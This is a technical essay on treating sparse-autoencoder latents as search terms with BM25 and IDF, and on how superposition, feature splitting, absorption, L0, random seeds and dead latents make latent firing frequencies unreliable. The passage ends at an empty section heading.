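Nothing in the formula requires the terms to be words. Clavié and colleagues list latents that respond to the word "bridge", to buying in its various phrasings, and to ancient history and archaeology. Such a vocabulary can match texts that have no words in common. Park and colleagues show a query about the womb for which ordinary BM25 missed the right passage because it used the word "uterus", while a latent for uterine anatomy fired on both. Han, Park and Seo (2026), in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, do the same for pictures, with latents that fire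 on image patches. The correspondence runs as follows:

| Text search | Search with features |
|---|---|
| Document | Passage or image |
| Term | Latent |
| Documents that contain the term | Items in which the latent fires |
| Number of occurrences | Activation, summed over tokens or patches |
| Document length | Total activation of all latents |

Summing activations would be equivalent to counting words if every firing had strength 1. Han and colleagues call the two mathematically equivalent, but one patch at strength 10 adds as much to the sum as ten patches at strength 1, and only the ten patches resemble a repeated word. Park and colleagues use the strength of one activation as their "term count", because their search model produces a single vector for each passage and so leaves no repeated firings to count.

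Activations also have no natural unit, whereas k₁ is measured in occurrences. With k₁ = 1.5, an activation of 0.1 gives 6 percent of the maximum, while an activation of 50 gives 97 percent, so the formula treats a latent with activations that large as simply present or absent. The right k₁ therefore depends on the scale of the SAE's activations. Han and colleagues use 1.5, Park and colleagues use values from 0.2 to 0.6, and Clavié and colleagues use 8. Because activations are magnitudes rather than counts, Clavié and colleagues first take the square root of each sum to shrink large values.

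The length correction also fits latents only loosely. Han and colleagues divide every image into 729 patches and keep 16 latents per patch, so every image has 11,664 firings and its total activation depends only on how strongly its latents fire. The correction is used in text because some authors are wordier than others, but images have no counterpart to wordiness. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the best b for one SAE was 3, although b = 1 already corrects in full proportion to length. At b = 3, K is negative for any passage whose total activation is below two thirds of the average, so a stronger activation lowers the latent's weight. That setting may suit the test data, but the argument from wordiness and coverage no longer supports it.

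Latents also co-occur. In Park and colleagues' example passage about prices in the 1960s, separate latents fire for financial benchmarks of 1960, for income, and for the culture of the 1960s and 70s. BM25 adds their weights as if each were independent evidence. If two latents always fire together, on the same 10 items out of 10,000, a match on both scores about 13.8. It should score about 6.9, because the second latent adds no information. Words have the same problem, as the Cranfield stems show. Training a larger SAE can make the problem worse for latents if it splits one property among several of them.

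Yang and colleagues use IDF without the rest of BM25. They multiply each latent's average activation by its IDF and compare two items by the cosine similarity of their weighted lists. Because both lists are weighted, each shared latent contributes in proportion to the square of its IDF. A latent that fires on 10 of 10,000 items has 2.3 times the IDF of one that fires on 500, so at equal activations it contributes 5.2 times as much to the cosine.

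### Three formulas and the negative weight

The published formulas for latents differ in small ways. Park and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use log(N/(1 + df)), where df is the document frequency, and Yang and colleagues also set negative results to zero. Clavié and colleagues use the relevance weight with 0.5 added to both counts, which keeps it finite when a latent fires in no items or in all of them. Han and colleagues add 1 inside the logarithm of that weight. For N = 10,000 items, the formulas give:

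| df | log(N/(1 + df)) | log((N − df + 0.5)/(df + 0.5)) | log(1 + (N − df + 0.5)/(df + 0.5)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 0.01 | −4.59 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 2.99 | 2.94 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 6.81 | 6.86 | 6.86 |
| 1 | 8.52 | 8.80 | 8.80 |

The choice of formula hardly matters for rare latents. For latents that are active in more than half of the items, the middle formula gives a negative weight, so an item loses points for sharing a latent with the query. If a query activates the latent in the first row, 9,900 items lose 4.59 points and the other 100 lose none. Lacking this generic latent then helps an item's ranking more than matching the query on a latent with a df of 500.

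The fault comes from assuming that p is always 0.5. Under that assumption, a term that occurs in 99 percent of all documents occurs in only half of the relevant ones, so its presence counts as evidence against relevance. There is no reason to expect such a common term to be much rarer among relevant documents. Robertson and Walker proposed in 1997 that p should rise with the term's overall frequency. For example, setting p = 1/(2 − q) gives about 0.5 for very rare terms and about 0.99 for a term in 99 percent of documents, and it makes the relevance weight exactly log(N/n). Adding 1 inside the logarithm has nearly the same effect, because the expression then simplifies to log((N + 1)/(df + 0.5)).

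Robertson describes terms that occur in more than half of the documents as rare in text search. One example is "flow-", which occurred in 72 percent of the Cranfield documents and in 12 of the 42 requests. The middle formula would give it a weight of −0.94. Negative weights are harder to ignore with latents, because Clavié and colleagues found a distinct group of latents that fire in nearly every document. In the passage about the 1960s, IDF reduced the generic latent for definitions to 0.00, which implies that it fires on about 99.9 percent of passages or more. The middle formula would give that latent a weight of −6.9 or lower. The latent for financial benchmarks of 1960 has an IDF of 6.42, so it fires on roughly one passage in 600.

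### Rarity without labels

IDF can be computed from counts alone, without labels, which is much of its appeal for dictionaries with millions of latents. But like any score based only on rarity, it gives the same value to a selective latent and to one that fires on the same number of unrelated items. Interpreting IDF as information doesn't solve this problem, because a meaningless event can be just as improbable as a meaningful one.

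In the relevance derivation, a latent that fires at random is as likely to fire on relevant items as on others, so p equals q and its correct weight is zero, however rare it is. IDF instead assumes that p is 0.5, so a random latent that fires on 10 of 10,000 items gets a weight of more than 6.8. If 20 such latents happen to fire on one query, up to 200 items gain at least 6.8 points by chance, more than they would gain from two real matches on latents with a df of 500.

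In word search, the high IDFs of rare misspellings and stray codes do limited harm because people seldom type them into a search box. Someone who types a rare word probably wants documents that contain it, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for p. But people don't choose which latents fire on their queries. In Park and colleagues' example of a failed search, the query asks which pathogen depends on living cells. After IDF weighting, the second-strongest latent on the query is one for the immune system and its response to stress and lifestyle. This latent also fires on the wrong passage that the search model ranked near the top, but it isn't among the latents listed for the right passage.

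Some researchers reduce the noise before they apply IDF. In Han and colleagues' system, about 3,100 of the 18,432 latents fire somewhere in an average image, many of them by chance on a few patches. They keep only the 16 latents with the largest sums in each image and calculate document frequency from those. This probably removes a lot of noise, but it can remove latents for small objects that cover only a few patches. It also makes rarity depend on how often a latent reaches the top 16, so a texture latent that fires weakly in every image counts as rare if it reaches the top 16 in one image out of a hundred.

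Yang and colleagues tested the worry more directly by applying the same weighting to a random dictionary, which matched items less well than the model's raw activations did. In their tasks, weighting by rarity was not enough unless the directions were learned.

The case for IDF is weaker still when there is no query and one only wants to rank the latents in a dictionary. All three formulas fall as df rises, so sorting latents by IDF gives the same order as sorting them by document frequency, rarest first (apart from ties where negative values are set to zero). The logarithm and the smoothing matter only when one adds the weights together or combines them with activations. The 1976 derivation doesn't apply either, since p and q have no meaning without something for the items to be relevant to.

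### Why the shape of the distribution matters

If every latent fired in the same number of items, IDF would multiply all scores by one constant and change no ranking. The more document frequencies vary across latents, the more the weighting affects the ranking.

IDF varies widely when firing frequencies follow a Zipf-like distribution. If the most common latent fires in all 10,000 items, the second in half of them, the third in a third, and so on, the IDF of the latent at rank r is log r, which is 0 at rank 1, 2.3 at rank 10 and 6.9 at rank 1,000. If latents also fire independently, two random items share about 1.64 latents on average. The most common latent accounts for 61 percent of these matches, and the top ten account for 94 percent. An unweighted count would therefore consist almost entirely of matches on common latents, which are weak evidence that two items are alike. Weighting by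 IDF sets the most common latent's contribution to zero.

If document frequency falls with rank r as r^−α, the IDF at rank r is α log r, so a larger α spreads the weights more widely. Han and colleagues fit exponents between 1.20 and 2.32 on seven image collections, compared with about 1 for words. The weighting can also become ineffective if an SAE keeps too many latents per patch, because most latents then fire somewhere in most images and nearly all the IDFs approach zero. Han and colleagues give this as the reason their search failed almost completely when they raised the number of latents kept per patch from 16 to 128.

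They also argue that the Zipf-like shape makes IDF a principled choice for visual features rather than a heuristic. This claims too much, because the shape shows that the weights will differ widely between latents but not that the rare latents are the ones that matter. Spärck Jones appealed to the Zipf curve when she chose her formula in 1972, but Robertson calls the argument "not a very strong one", partly because Zipf's law counts occurrences and IDF counts documents. The derivation he accepts doesn't use the curve. It relies on the guess that about half of the relevant items contain any given query term, and only experiments can show how good that guess is for latents.

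## Why distributed representations make firing counts unreliable

Firing frequency, document frequency and IDF are all calculated from the number of inputs on which something fires. For a raw unit in a distributed representation, that number combines firings caused by several properties.

### Counts on mixed units

Suppose a unit responds to 20 unrelated properties, each present on 0.5 percent of inputs and independent of the others. The unit is silent only when all 20 are absent, so it fires on

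1 − (1 − 0.005)^20 = 9.5 percent

of inputs. A cleaner unit in the same layer responds to one property, present on 5 percent. A ranking by rarity puts the clean unit ahead of the mixed one, even though each property that the mixed unit detects is ten times rarer. If the inputs are whole documents, the IDF is 3.00 for the clean unit and 2.35 for the mixed one, while a detector for just one of the 20 properties would get 5.30. The count alone doesn't reveal the mixture, because a unit for a single property present on 9.5 percent of inputs would have the same count.

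The count also depends on the axes used to measure activity. Suppose two features each have their own unit and are each active on 1 percent of inputs, independently and always at strength 1. After the 45-degree rotation from Shi and colleagues' example, the first feature produces the activations (0.71, 0.71), the second produces (−0.71, 0.71), and the two together produce (0, 1.41). The counts change, and how they change depends on the rule for calling a unit active.

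| Rule | Each unit before rotation | Unit 1 after rotation | Unit 2 after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not zero | 1% | 1.98% | 1.99% |
| Above zero | 1% | 0.99% | 1.99% |
| Above 0.8 | 1% | 0% | 0.01% |

The first rule makes both features seem twice as common as they are. The last rule almost never counts them, because 0.71 falls below the threshold.

Some layers have no correct choice of axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that one can multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, which changes the coordinates but not the model's behavior. This applies to word embeddings and to the residual stream, the running total to which the layers of a language model add their outputs. Counting how often the 300th coordinate of the residual stream is active therefore reveals nothing about the model's behavior, since a model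 that behaves identically could have a different count. In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, the axes do affect the computation. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with units, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Mixing more features makes the counts useless, not just wrong. If every unit carries a small part of 1,000 independent features, each active on 1 percent of inputs, then every unit is nonzero on 99.996 percent of inputs. In a fully dense code, every unit is nonzero on every input, so all units have an IDF of zero and tie for last in a ranking by rarity. Raising the threshold above zero would separate the units again, but the ranking would then reflect how strongly they respond to the mixture, not how rare its features are.

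### Rarity encourages overlap

This would matter less for rare features if networks gave them units of their own. The theory of superposition predicts the opposite.

Suppose two independent features share a unit, one as positive activation and the other as negative, and each is active on a fraction p of inputs. They interfere only when both are active, which happens on p² of inputs, so each feature is affected by interference in a fraction p of its appearances. That is one in ten for features active on 10 percent of inputs, and one in a thousand for features active on 0.1 percent. The benefit of storing a feature shrinks in proportion to p, but the harm from interference shrinks in proportion to p², so sharing a unit becomes more worthwhile as features become rarer.

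*Toy Models of Superposition* shows this in small networks trained to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The example here has five features of varying importance and a layer of two units. When every feature is always active, the network gives the two most important features a direction each and drops the other three. When each feature is active on a fifth of inputs, it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each is active on a tenth, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

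In a further experiment, the researchers used five equally important features. Four were active on 5 percent of inputs, and the researchers varied how often the fifth was active. As that feature became rarer, it took up less space and the others moved toward it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes a similar pattern in toy networks with 1,000 features. More frequent features tended to be better represented, and nearly all features were either stored at about full strength or not stored at all. A rare feature in such a network thus either shares its units or is missing, and counting the activity of raw units gives wrong results in both cases. If a property present on 0.01 percent of inputs shares a unit with one present on 1 percent, the unit fires on 1.01 percent, and about 99 of every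 100 firings come from the more common property.

The toy networks also tend to overlap features that seldom or never occur together. The polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues found in their small language model seems to be an example, since few passages contain more than one of its four triggers. Overlapping such features makes the firing count slightly less reliable. If the 20 properties in the first example never occurred together, the unit would fire on 10 percent of inputs instead of 9.5 percent.

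Bricken and colleagues found that units still responded to mixtures of properties in networks trained to have few units active at a time, even when only one could be active. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one property, the next word is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise one of three equally likely words, so the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two of the properties, there are always two equally likely words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron, which fires on half of all inputs even though each property is present in only a quarter of them.

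### What an SAE repairs, and what it splits

An SAE is meant to find the feature directions themselves, whether or not they line up with the layer's units. If it found the two directions in the rotation example, each of its latents would fire on the correct 1 percent of inputs, and rotating the layer's axes wouldn't change this. For the layers of real language models, firing counts for latents are therefore clearly better than firing counts for units. But they depend on how finely the SAE divides the activity.

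In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specialised ones in a larger dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas. Bricken and colleagues first described the effect for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one preferred letters, one preferred digits, and one responded to strings that encode ordinary text. Together they seemed to cover what the single latent had covered, so each must fire on fewer tokens than the single latent did, even though the network and the text were the same.

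Splitting a latent into more specialised ones can lower token counts more than document counts. If a base64 latent splits into one for letters and one for digits, both fire in largely the same documents, because most long base64 strings contain both kinds of character. Their document frequencies may hardly fall, so their IDF may hardly rise. Splitting a mathematics latent into latents for algebra and geometry also divides the documents, so IDF rises.

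Larger dictionaries also combine the latents of smaller ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three shapes in three colours. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on every input. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active. SAE training favours codes with fewer active latents, so it favours the nine. If all nine combinations are equally common, each latent fires on 33 percent of inputs in the small dictionary and 11 percent in the large one. A ranking of the larger dictionary would contain no entry for "blue".

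Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, eight trained on the language model GPT-2 Small and two on Gemma 2 2B. Some latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstruction when added to it, so they carried information it had missed. Others duplicated latents already there and made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced those latents. Some of the replacements resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. The researchers also trained an SAE on the latent directions of another SAE, and it split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

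A latent in a large dictionary can therefore fire rarely for at least three reasons: it may detect a rare property that smaller dictionaries missed, a fragment of a common property, or the overlap of several common properties. Firing counts don't distinguish these cases, so someone who ranks latents by rarity to find unusual things the network has learned would get all three kinds when they want only the first.

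### Absorption

Splitting is fairly easy to recognise because each new latent has a clear description, but absorption is harder to notice. A general latent seems to remain in the larger dictionary, but it does not fire on certain inputs that fit its description because a more specific latent fires instead.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show how this arises in a toy example with four features that point in perpendicular directions. One feature is active on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. An SAE with four latents learns to reconstruct the sum of the features. When the features are independent, the SAE recovers all four exactly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features, the child, active only when the common feature, the parent, was active, just as a word can be "short" only if it starts with S. They kept the child's overall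 rate at 5 percent.

The SAE's latent for the parent now fired only when the parent was active without the child, which was on 20 percent of inputs instead of 25. The child's latent still fired on 5 percent, but its direction had become the sum of the parent and child directions, so it could reconstruct both by itself.

This happens because training penalizes activity. With directions of length 1, firing both latents at strength 1 adds 2 to the penalty. Firing one latent along the combined direction gives the same reconstruction but adds only √2, or about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, so more training wouldn't remove it. A parent can also have many children. If more children that are never active together took over another 15 percent of inputs, the parent's latent would fire on 5 percent and would look as rare as any of theirs.

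For a test on real models, the researchers chose the first letter of a word because the correct answer is known for every input. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with an unfinished line for a new word, such as "dog has the first letter:". For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a single direction) on the activations at the new word, using 80 percent of the words for training and the rest for testing. They then looked for the matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

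In one of these SAEs, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and its variants, fired instead. Latent 6510's direction was about five times as similar to the probe's, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

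Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for S over other letters far more than zeroing any other latent did. When they first deleted the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So latent 1085 affected spelling through its "starts with S" component, which a reader would not expect from its description.

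To measure how common this is, they collected the words on which the probe was right but none of the main latents for the letter fired. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more frequent in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones.

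The researchers expect their measure to undercount absorption, since it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly. They also set its cutoffs by inspecting examples, and the measure doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another position. These 2024 results cover small models and one kind of property, so they don't measure how often absorption affects other kinds, such as topics. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found no evidence of absorption in SAEs trained on another part of the network, but noted that the measure may not suit that part.

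Where absorption occurs, it systematically distorts a ranking by lowering the counts of general latents but not those of specific ones. General properties therefore look rarer than they are, and this effect grows with dictionary size. Absorption also lowers recall while leaving precision high, and can make a general latent look narrowly selective.

### The choice of L0

In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the average firing frequency is 0.15 percent at an L0 of 50 and 0.61 percent at an L0 of 200. Multiplying every latent's frequency by four would leave the rankings the same, but changing L0 also changes the latents' directions, so the rankings can change too.

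Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show this using artificial data with known features. In their smallest example, five features are each active on 40 percent of inputs, so two are active on average, and one of the five tends to appear with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each gained a component in the direction of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlation was negative, the latents gained a negative component in that direction.

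A larger example had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the average latent fired on 10 percent of inputs when it should have fired on 22 percent. Every latent in this SAE was a mixture, and those for the most common features were the worst affected. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a hand-built SAE with the correct directions at the same L0, so choosing by reconstruction error would mean selecting the wrong dictionary. At an L0 of 18, which is too high, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures.

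Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average overlap between the directions in a dictionary, since mixing makes them more alike. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this overlap rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. An L0 of about 200 also gave the best results across more than 100 classification tasks that used only a few latents each. Many public SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100. The researchers trust the measure more for ruling out values that are much too low than for finding the best one, because in some layers the overlap stays nearly flat over a wide range of L0.

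The first-letter experiments suggest lower L0 values. The public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had their cleanest letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, though Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an ideal L0 from this because results varied by letter. Letter latents had high precision and low recall in sparser SAEs and the reverse in denser ones, so the latent for a given letter fires too rarely in one SAE and too often in another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single SAE's L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, no single correction would fix all its firing counts.

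### Random seeds

Two SAEs with the same size, L0 and training data learn different dictionaries if their seeds differ. The seed determines the random numbers that training starts from.

Paulo and Belrose measured how much SAEs differ when only the seed changes, training pairs on the same data in the same order. They matched the latents one to one to maximize total similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. By this test, two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42 percent of their 32,768 latents. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30 percent. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. The test is not especially strict. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of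 about 46 degrees, so even two shared latents could fire on somewhat different inputs.

Latents that fire rarely tend to be less reproducible across SAEs than those that fire often. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the latents that fired most often were in all nine SAEs and those that fired least often were in only one, but between these extremes many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from 96 seeds on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs had a similar one and unstable if at most 5 percent did. On average, stable latents fired on 0.44 percent of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18 percent.

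Much of the instability may come from the same arbitrary choice of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents occupied a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable ones, and that this part was much the same from seed to seed. Each SAE seemed to cover the same region with a different set of directions. To test whether this could explain the instability, they made artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in all directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also located the plane, but latents for the 20 features in it reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. When one does, its firing frequency depends on a choice of axes that another run would have made differently, much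 as with the two rotated features.

The type of SAE affects how stable the latents are more than the amount of training does. Even with 10 billion tokens of training data, about 8 percent of latents remained unstable. The next table compares several SAE designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

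| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The older design with a penalty is by far the most reproducible, but it reconstructs the activations less well. Among the top-k SAEs, a higher L0 makes the dictionary less stable, and Paulo and Belrose found the same for Pythia. The advice to raise L0 to avoid mixtures therefore has a drawback, at least within the range these two studies tested.

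### What a count measures

A firing frequency therefore depends on the dictionary, the threshold and the dataset together, and the dictionary depends on the SAE's size, L0, design and seed. Saying that a latent fires on 0.01 percent of tokens can accurately describe one SAE on one corpus, but the count by itself doesn't show that the network has a feature that is active on 0.01 percent of text.

One reply is that a ranking can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a complete list of the network's features. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary may summarize a larger set of features, which would make the exact number of latents less important.

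Text search gives this reply some support. Spärck Jones counted word stems, and counting whole words or phrases would have given different document frequencies. Her weighting still improved retrieval, because it only had to separate more informative terms from less informative ones within a single vocabulary. Similarly, a search engine built on latents needs to use the same SAE for its queries and documents, but IDF is useful there if it improves the results, even if another seed would have produced different latents with different weights.

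The reply is weaker when the ranking itself is the result, for example when someone reads the 200 rarest latents to learn what unusual things a network can detect. There is then no search score to judge the list by, and a second seed might produce a substantially different list. One can check this by training another SAE, or build a dictionary from directions that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the latents most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Rarity in such a dictionary would depend less on the seed, but would still depend on the dictionary's size, its L0 and the text used for counting.

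## How often features fire in trained networks

To measure how often the latents in a dictionary fire, researchers run a large sample of text through the network and plot a histogram of the latents' log firing frequencies. The histogram is a broad hump because some latents fire much more often than others. Some early dictionaries also had a second hump far to the left, made up of latents that hardly ever fired.

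### The cluster of very rare latents

Bricken and colleagues reported this second hump in 2023. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents that they studied most closely, about 4 percent were dead and another 7 percent formed a separate cluster that fired very rarely. A researcher who replicated the work later that year, on a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, found a much bigger cluster. About 60 percent of the latents fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens, with a clear gap between their firing rates and those of the ordinary 40 percent.

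The replication suggests that a latent can fire very rarely without being a specialised detector. Almost all of the very rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction, which, together with an offset, determines when a latent fires. For 97.5 percent of them, the cosine similarity with the cluster's average direction was above 0.95. Latents that share a direction but have different offsets may not fire on exactly the same inputs, but they tend to fire together. On one input, 95 percent of the cluster fired at once. The researcher mostly failed to find a meaning in the inputs that activated these latents, and leaving out the whole cluster only lowered a score for reconstruction quality from 92 to 91 percent.

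The apparent collection of many rare detectors was therefore closer to many copies of one uninterpretable detector. The histogram doesn't show this because it counts each latent separately. Weighting latents by IDF would make the problem worse. Suppose 6,000 latents in a dictionary of 10,000 belong to such a cluster, and each fires on 1 token in 10,000. If we treat every token as an item, each of these latents has an IDF of 9.2. Two tokens that activate the same 95 percent of the cluster share 5,700 latents and get a match score of about 52,500. Two tokens that share five unrelated latents of the same rarity get a score of only 46, although this is much better evidence of a real similarity.

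One proposed explanation is that the very rare latents are dying. If a latent's firing doesn't improve the reconstruction, the training penalty on activity pushes it to fire less, and its direction and offset can shift until almost none of the data activates it. The best direction for avoiding the data would be much the same for every useless latent, so they would converge on it. The few inputs that still activated them would share only their position at the edge of the data. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so the process slows down as it fires less often, and the latent could remain nearly dead for a very long time.

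Bricken and colleagues reported that with longer training, more of the very rare latents stopped firing altogether. In their ordinary latents, the encoder and decoder directions were closely aligned, as expected if a latent detects a direction and writes it back. In the rare cluster, the two directions were mostly unrelated. With a second random seed, the replication found the same encoder direction shared by the rare latents, which makes sense if that direction depends on the shape of the data.

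However, a dying latent should fire less and less often, and in the replication, latents that had fired on fewer than 1 token in 100,000 began firing more often after about 1.6 billion training tokens. By 2 billion tokens, most of them fired on between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000. The training code kept resetting latents that fell below 1 in 100,000, so this wasn't a clean test. A better one would leave some of the rare latents alone and track how often they fire. The cluster also doesn't always appear. When the same researcher trained SAEs on the layer outputs of a two-layer model, few latents were very rare, though some were completely dead.

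### Dead latents

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three SAEs, an average of fewer than 300 latents fired per token, which limits how often the average live latent can fire.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents | Average frequency of a live latent, at most |
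|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 token in 3,400 |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 token in 9,100 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 token in 39,000 |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. Some of its 22 million "dead" latents may be alive. A latent that fires on average once in 20 million tokens has a 61 percent chance of not firing in 10 million, so a 10-million-token test would misclassify most latents that rare. They would be among the rarest in the dictionary, and a ranking by rarity is supposed to put those first.

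Researchers have several ways to keep latents firing. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for latents that had stopped firing and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents died without any remedy, so they made two changes. They started training with each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, so that every latent began by detecting what it would write. They also added a loss term that measures how well the best-matching dead latents can reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Training can then update the dead latents even though they contribute nothing to the main output. These changes kept the share of dead latents in their GPT-4 dictionary down to 7 percent.

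O'Neill and colleagues used a similar second term for their SAEs on paper abstracts. Latents died during training only in the sparsest SAEs, which had 16 active latents per abstract, and all the dead latents had recovered by the end.

When a remedy revives a dead latent, that latent has to represent something the rest of the dictionary misses, which will often be something rare. These remedies therefore presumably increase the number of rare latents, and two dictionaries with different remedies could have quite different shares of rare latents for that reason alone.

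Each latent in a larger dictionary also fires fewer times during training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE on GPT-4 grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. If the number of active latents per token stays the same, the firings per latent are proportional to n^0.65 / n, or n^−0.35, so a dictionary 16 times as large finishes training with 38 percent as many firings per latent. They point out that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the training signal for each latent would approach zero.

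### How sparsity and dictionary size move the histogram

In a top-k SAE, k and the number of latents n fix the average firing frequency at k/n, but not how the firings are divided among the latents. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs with many combinations of k and n on 153,000 computer science abstracts and reported the mean log frequency for each. Undoing the log gives the geometric mean, a typical frequency that is less affected than the average by a few very common latents.

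| k | Average, 3,072 latents | Typical, 3,072 latents | Average, 12,288 latents | Typical, 12,288 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.52% | 0.19% | 0.13% | 0.023% |
| 32 | 1.04% | 0.50% | 0.26% | 0.088% |
| 64 | 2.08% | 1.3% | 0.52% | 0.33% |
| 128 | 4.17% | 2.9% | 1.04% | 0.82% |

If all latents fired equally often, the typical frequency would equal the average, so the ratio of the average to the typical frequency roughly measures how unequal the frequencies are. In the larger dictionary, this ratio is 5.7 at k = 16 but only 1.3 at k = 128. Raising k makes latents fire more often and at more similar rates, which O'Neill and colleagues describe as a sharper peak that moves to the right. IDF therefore has less effect in the denser SAEs.

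Increasing the number of latents has the opposite effect in the sparse SAEs. At k = 16, going from 3,072 to 12,288 latents divides the average frequency by four and the typical frequency by eight. At k = 128, the same increase divides the typical frequency by only 3.6. So the extra latents in a large, sparse dictionary fire disproportionately rarely.

These figures can mislead when k and n change together. Of the three SAEs the paper focuses on, the largest has three times as many latents as the smallest and four times the k, so its average latent has to fire more often. This is why, even though it seems to contradict the table, the largest SAE has the highest mean log frequency.

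The same experiment on 272,000 astrophysics abstracts gave erratic results. One SAE has a mean log frequency of −6.27, which is impossible if every latent fired at least once, as the paper reports, because a latent that fired on only one abstract would have a log frequency of −5.43. Perhaps some latents never fired and the calculation gave them an arbitrary low value. The computer science results don't have this problem, but they come from one kind of text and one embedding model, with one vector per abstract, so the exact ratios may not apply to SAEs that work token by token.

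At the dense extreme, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small with 2,048 latents, of which 512 are active on each token (k = 512), so the average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens. They note that many of its latents fire extremely often, and that several trends from their sparser SAEs no longer hold.

### How the training method changes the frequencies

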